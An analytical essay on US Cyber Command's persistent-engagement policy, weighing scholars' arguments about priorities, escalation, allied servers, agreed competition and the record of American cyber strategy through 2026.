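Cyber Command put great weight on speed and agility. Lin and Smeets feared that these would become buzzwords, because acting faster would require significantly reorganizing the government. The command listed areas in which it wanted more speed, including policy guidance and investment, but it did not list specific reforms. Schneider later identified one obstacle in the military's joint planning process, which allocates people and authority mainly in response to a triggering event, such as an attack on an ally. Task forces devoted to one opponent had proved more important than this process in cyber campaigns.

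### Too many opponents

The command described its various adversaries at some length in the 2018 vision, but proposed to contest them all "wherever found". Lin and Smeets expected it to need different methods against the Islamic State and against China. In their November essay, they added that Russia and China conduct very different campaigns, so defending forward should differ between them too. Miller and Pollard identified some of the factors that matter when choosing how to act against a particular adversary. The United States can press a weaker state harder, because that state usually has fewer ways to escalate, but a small state that believes its survival is at stake may escalate anyway.

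US Cyber Command also has to choose among its adversaries. Lin and Smeets doubted that Muhammad Ali could have won 56 of his 61 professional fights if he had faced all his opponents at once. In May they acknowledged that the command had discussed priorities, but in November they wrote that it had not. The earlier description is more accurate, because the command did plan to concentrate on capable states and violent extremists. But this rules out little, since the vision names four states and two terrorist organizations as threats and leaves mainly criminals and hacktivists for lower priority.

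The Pentagon's later focus on China and Russia made Lin and Smeets less worried that the United States would overextend itself, but in May 2019 Schneider still considered priorities one of the biggest problems with persistent engagement. Naming two main rivals does not determine how many people should work on each, or which operations to drop when Iran or a criminal gang causes an emergency. The shortage of forces has continued. In September 2026 the Pentagon's cyber chief, Katie Sutton, said that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what its forces could fulfill (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

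## Could a more powerful United States make cyberspace less stable?

US Cyber Command wanted the United States to become more powerful in cyberspace, and expected cyberspace to become more stable as a result. In their November 2018 essay, Lin and Smeets treated power and stability as separate outcomes. They measured American power relative to that of adversaries, and described a more stable cyberspace as one with less conflict and with norms of acceptable behavior. Other scholars had mainly warned that the new policy could cause escalation, without explaining how.

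Lin and Smeets discuss the same topic more systematically in their chapter in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*. The table shows the four possible combinations and the paths they described as leading to each.

| | United States more powerful | United States less powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace more stable | Friction works at once; matters worsen before they improve; or adversaries are cautious from the start | No path described |
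| Cyberspace less stable | Rivals' cyber budgets grow; norms erode; allies object; or losing actors lash out | The United States overextends itself |

The two lower cells overlap somewhat, because rivals that spend more on hacking may also reduce America's relative power. No scenario in the essay results in a weaker United States and a more stable cyberspace. The chapter's figures, listed in the book's table of contents (Brookings 2018), also cover only "win/win", "win/lose" and "lose/lose" scenarios.

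No American commander would aim for the empty cell, but the United States could choose it by giving up some advantage in exchange for calm. Jason Healey and his Columbia colleague Jack Snyder, a political scientist, describe such a trade in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026). They think China would rely less on its riskiest cyber operations if the United States accepted it as the dominant power in its region. They don't recommend this, and few in Washington would consider it.

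### The paths to a calmer cyberspace

In Lin and Smeets's simplest favorable scenario, friction makes foreign hackers' work harder from the beginning. Their governments have no strong incentive to escalate because the United States might respond with conventional force. This scenario therefore depends on deterrence as well as disruption, since adversaries must fear an American military response.

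Some participants at Cyber Command's first symposium argued that matters might get worse before they got better. Lin and Smeets thought this could happen in two ways. American forces might at first be too weak to seize the initiative, then improve. They found this plausible, because the command's teams had officially reached full operational capability but still needed time to learn to work well together. Alternatively, adversaries might become more hostile for a while and then less so. Lin and Smeets considered this much less likely, because they expected adversaries to adapt rather than cut back, and more hostile actors to appear. The security company FireEye had just reported a growing number of advanced hacking groups from countries other than Russia and China.

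Better American forces would make cyberspace more stable only if other governments also reduced their attacks, and Lin and Smeets doubted that they would. The prediction is also hard to test, because one would expect attacks to rise if the policy were failing, but also early on if it were going to succeed. In 2018, Healey asked for a timeline and for criteria that would show the policy was definitely not working.

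Adversaries might also become cautious as soon as they read the new American strategies. Lin and Smeets called this "deterrence through a strategy of persistence" and thought it unlikely. They cited the Senate hearing on Paul Nakasone's nomination to lead the National Security Agency. Senator Dan Sullivan said that adversaries did not fear the United States, and Nakasone agreed and said this was not good. When Senator Ben Sasse asked whether China had reason to worry about an American response, Nakasone answered that adversaries had not seen enough of a response to change their behavior. He was describing their reaction to years of restraint, so his testimony supports Lin and Smeets's view that publishing a strategy was unlikely to deter adversaries, but it is little evidence of how they would react to the operations themselves.

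### The paths to more conflict

Lin and Smeets saw a strong possibility that the American vision would lead other countries to spend more on hacking. Research on the spread of weapons of mass destruction has shown that interest groups inside a country can increase demand for them. Similarly, officials in other countries who want a larger cyber command can point to the American one when they ask for money.

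In *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from the British defense think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel writes that European and other states have publicly signaled renewed interest in offensive cyber capabilities of their own. Many of these states are American allies, and Hurel mentions their interest alongside growing uncertainty about their partnership with Washington, which is a different cause from the one Lin and Smeets proposed.

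More American operations below the threshold of armed conflict might also weaken the norms that support stability. A government that breaks into foreign networks every day will find it harder to persuade others to stay out of its own. The damage would be smaller if the norms had little influence to begin with, and some observers already took the large amount of hacking as proof that governments valued it too much to stop.

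Conflict could also grow because the policy was succeeding. Lin and Smeets compared this with the Islamic State, which was keen to recruit attackers in Europe and elsewhere as it lost territory in the Middle East. Such attacks did not change the balance of power, but they showed that the group was still to be feared. A government that was losing in cyberspace might likewise launch noisier attacks to gain attention or turn international opinion against American policy. The comparison is loose, since a terrorist group benefits from notoriety while a spy agency usually depends on secrecy. But the policy's defenders accept a more general version of the argument, which is why *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019), a reply to Smeets, asked the winning side to show restraint. To do that, the United States would have to know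 how close its opponent was to escalating.

In the worst case, the United States would take on too many opponents at once and become weaker while cyberspace became less stable.

### Operating on allied servers

Lin and Smeets mentioned only briefly that the policy might strain relations with allies. In *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, Smeets (2019) argued that this strain could matter more than the policy's effect on adversaries.

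American military doctrine divides cyberspace into blue space, the networks that the United States and its partners protect; red space, whatever an adversary controls; and gray space, everything else. Controlling a system means being able to direct it while keeping others from doing so. If Russian military intelligence controls a server in the Netherlands, the server counts as red even though it is in an allied country. A Dutch company's server remains gray if Russian hackers only have secret access to it. Even a command that operated only in red space would therefore end up operating in allied countries.

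American spies had long entered other countries' networks to watch adversaries or to reach a target elsewhere. Under the new policy, the military also wanted to disrupt what it found there. Smeets knew of only one precedent, in which Cyber Command erased Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. American officials notified the German government in some way but did not ask for its consent first, which caused much frustration.

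The United States could ask allies for permission before acting on their networks, but Smeets acknowledged that talks with an ally could take two months, while an opportunity to disrupt hackers may pass within days. An adversary such as Russia could exploit this by routing its operations through a country that is close to the United States but refuses to let American forces act on its networks. Cyber Command would then have to tolerate the operation or anger the ally. Smeets gave no example of an adversary doing this, though Russia could try it with little effort.

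Lin and Smeets also asked whether allies would adopt the American approach or keep to strategies based on deterrence. The British response has been mixed. Conrad Prince writes for RUSI that Britain still puts resilience first and has often been weakest at actively countering threats, but that its offensive capability could help it prove its value to Washington. The United States needs its allies more as it does more abroad. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, the Council on Foreign Relations criticizes the latest American strategy for offering no framework for the access and coordination that offensive operations require.

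### Agreed competition

Fischerkeller and Harknett make the strongest case that persistence makes cyberspace more stable, including in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), which they wrote with Emily Goldman. They start by arguing that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact. Their *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019) adds Herman Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which enemies in a limited war often fight within unwritten boundaries. The two sides need not share the same rules or intend to keep them forever. They learn through repeated encounters which moves the other side will treat as escalation.

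Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have reached a similar understanding in cyberspace, which they call "agreed competition". It covers everything between inactivity and operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack. States have a reason to stay within these limits because a long campaign of small intrusions can bring them strategic gains without a war. They have not yet settled which acts are acceptable within the limits. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states to work this out by acting, countering each other and adjusting, and a more active United States to speed up the process.

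Their example is North Korea, which steals money online to get around sanctions. The United States tries to stop the thefts and North Korea keeps stealing, but both seem to have avoided manipulating the currency, which would undermine the global financial system. This may be a tacit limit, as Fischerkeller and Harknett suggest. But North Korea also wants the money it steals to keep its value, so it might have held back without any bargaining.

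Miller and Pollard supported persistent engagement but objected to the term "agreed competition". They considered Chinese theft of intellectual property and Russian election interference neither "agreed" nor "competition", and wanted the United States to treat them as unacceptable hostile acts. Fischerkeller and Harknett had already denied that Washington accepted such acts, so the dispute is partly about wording.

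A harder problem is how anyone learns the limits. In their reply to Smeets, Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote that American counter-campaigns are simply moves in the competition, not declarations that a rival's conduct is unacceptable. But if the United States disrupts espionage, theft and election interference whenever it can, a Russian officer whose servers stop working cannot tell which of these Washington considers intolerable. To teach a limit, the United States would have to announce it or respond differently when someone crosses it.

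Healey and Snyder doubt that rivals would understand each other even then. They compare persistent engagement with tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind. Tit-for-tat did best in Robert Axelrod's 1980 experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Players in that game know what counts as cheating, but governments often don't. Americans saw Russia's interference in the 2016 election as an unprovoked attack, but according to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin meant it partly as retaliation for the Olympic doping scandal and the Panama Papers (a leak of offshore financial records), both of which he blamed on the United States.

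Healey and Snyder also distinguish two kinds of limited competition. In a balanced competition, neither side seeks supremacy, so each may stay within limits out of prudence. In a competition for dominance, losing is costly, and the rivals are likely to take growing risks before one gives in. They think cyber persistence theory leans toward the balanced kind, while American leaders increasingly want dominance. The Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Fischerkeller and Harknett could therefore be right about how a balanced competition settles down but wrong about what American policy will produce. Fischerkeller and Harknett largely agree with Lin and Smeets on the dangers and differ mainly on how likely they are.

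### American strategy after 2018

The Biden administration kept the policy but expressed more caution. In its *2023 Cyber Strategy*, the Department of Defense promised to keep defending forward, pay close attention to how adversaries perceived its operations, and "manage the risk of unintended escalation", a risk Cyber Command had not mentioned in 2018. The department had also learned that cyber capabilities deter very little when held in reserve or used in isolation. It planned more "hunt forward" operations, in which American teams and allies search the allies' networks together for malicious activity. These operations avoid the problem of consent, but they don't help when the server belongs to a country that has not invited the Americans.

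Brooking and Lonergan (2023), who both helped write the strategy, explain the changes in *Welcome to Cyber Realism*. They say the strategy made persistent engagement part of "campaigning", the Pentagon's term for linking military activities over time toward a common objective. They also point out that the department promised to reinforce norms of responsible behavior without saying what those norms were. This omission was significant because the policy was meant to bring stability through accepted rules.

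The Trump administration dropped much of the caution. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the White House promised to defeat adversaries in cyberspace before they breach American networks, and not to confine its responses to cyberspace. The document doesn't contain the word "escalation" and mentions "stability" only once, in a sentence about ensuring that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to it. The administration also wants to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to expand network defense and disruption. Erica Lonergan, writing for RUSI, sees the strategy as largely continuous with those of 2018 and 2023, and finds a growing consensus in Washington that the country should worry less about escalation.

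She identifies one significant departure, the White House's plan to give private companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". This could make tacit bargaining harder, because a foreign government would have to work out whether an intrusion came from Cyber Command and reflected American policy, or came from a company acting for its own reasons. Healey and Snyder describe a similar problem within the government, where the military might tolerate a Chinese intrusion as normal spying while the Justice Department indicts the people responsible.

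### The record after eight years

In September 2026, Healey and Snyder found no obvious reduction in hostile activity since Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, and wrote that the consequences of cyber campaigns kept getting worse. They noted that the command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which it convinced an adversary to back down. The policy's supporters also describe a worsening trend. In 2023 the Department of Defense wrote that malicious activity was growing in volume and severity, and Brooking and Lonergan wrote that the number of publicly known attacks was rising steeply each year.

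This does not show that the policy failed, because attacks may have increased faster without it. The number of known attacks also depends on how many computers there are to attack and how well defenders detect intrusions.

The trend does count against the command's 2018 prediction that adversaries would move resources to defense and attack less. It also makes the "worse before better" account less believable with each year, although nobody set a deadline. Fischerkeller and Harknett could reply that the United States has not been persistent enough. In July 2021, three years into the policy, they wrote that the country still had to halt its loss of relative advantage, and called for a more fundamental change of strategy. That reply may be correct, but no result could count against the theory if a fall in attacks is evidence that persistence works and a rise is evidence that the country needs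 more of it.

Lin and Smeets also gave too little attention, as they admitted, to the risks of leaving American policy unchanged. Those risks were considerable, even if restraint provoked nobody. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, an article in The National Interest, gives the example of North Korea, whose online thefts paid for the nuclear and missile programs that sanctions were supposed to prevent.

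The record on escalation is more favorable to the policy. Brooking and Lonergan observed in 2023 that even the most spectacular intrusions, such as China's compromise of critical infrastructure on Guam, had not led to escalation between rival states. So far, the United States has operated much more actively without the violent spiral that some critics feared. But persistence may not be the reason. In early 2019, when the new policy was less than a year old, Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote that states already tacitly understood the upper limit.

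The limit may also depend on circumstances outside cyberspace. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues in general terms that geopolitical conditions determine how cyber operations contribute to escalation. Healey and Snyder think the apparent calm may simply reflect the long absence of war between great powers. Hacking can give governments a way to compete without using force in quiet times, but it may not relieve enough pressure as crises multiply. Healey and Snyder also consider a cyber version of mutually assured destruction slightly more plausible than before, because AI is exposing more vulnerabilities and improving offensive capabilities.

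Healey and Snyder's best evidence for a different approach predates 2018. In 2013 President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, publicly told China that its theft of intellectual property endangered the whole relationship between the two countries. After sustained political pressure, China drastically reduced such operations, according to senior American cyber officials and FireEye. Healey and Snyder call this one of the steepest drops in adversary activity, and no military cyber operation caused it. But China might have cut back for reasons of its own, a weakness this example shares with the evidence for persistence. Some theft also continued after Xi Jinping promised to stop it.
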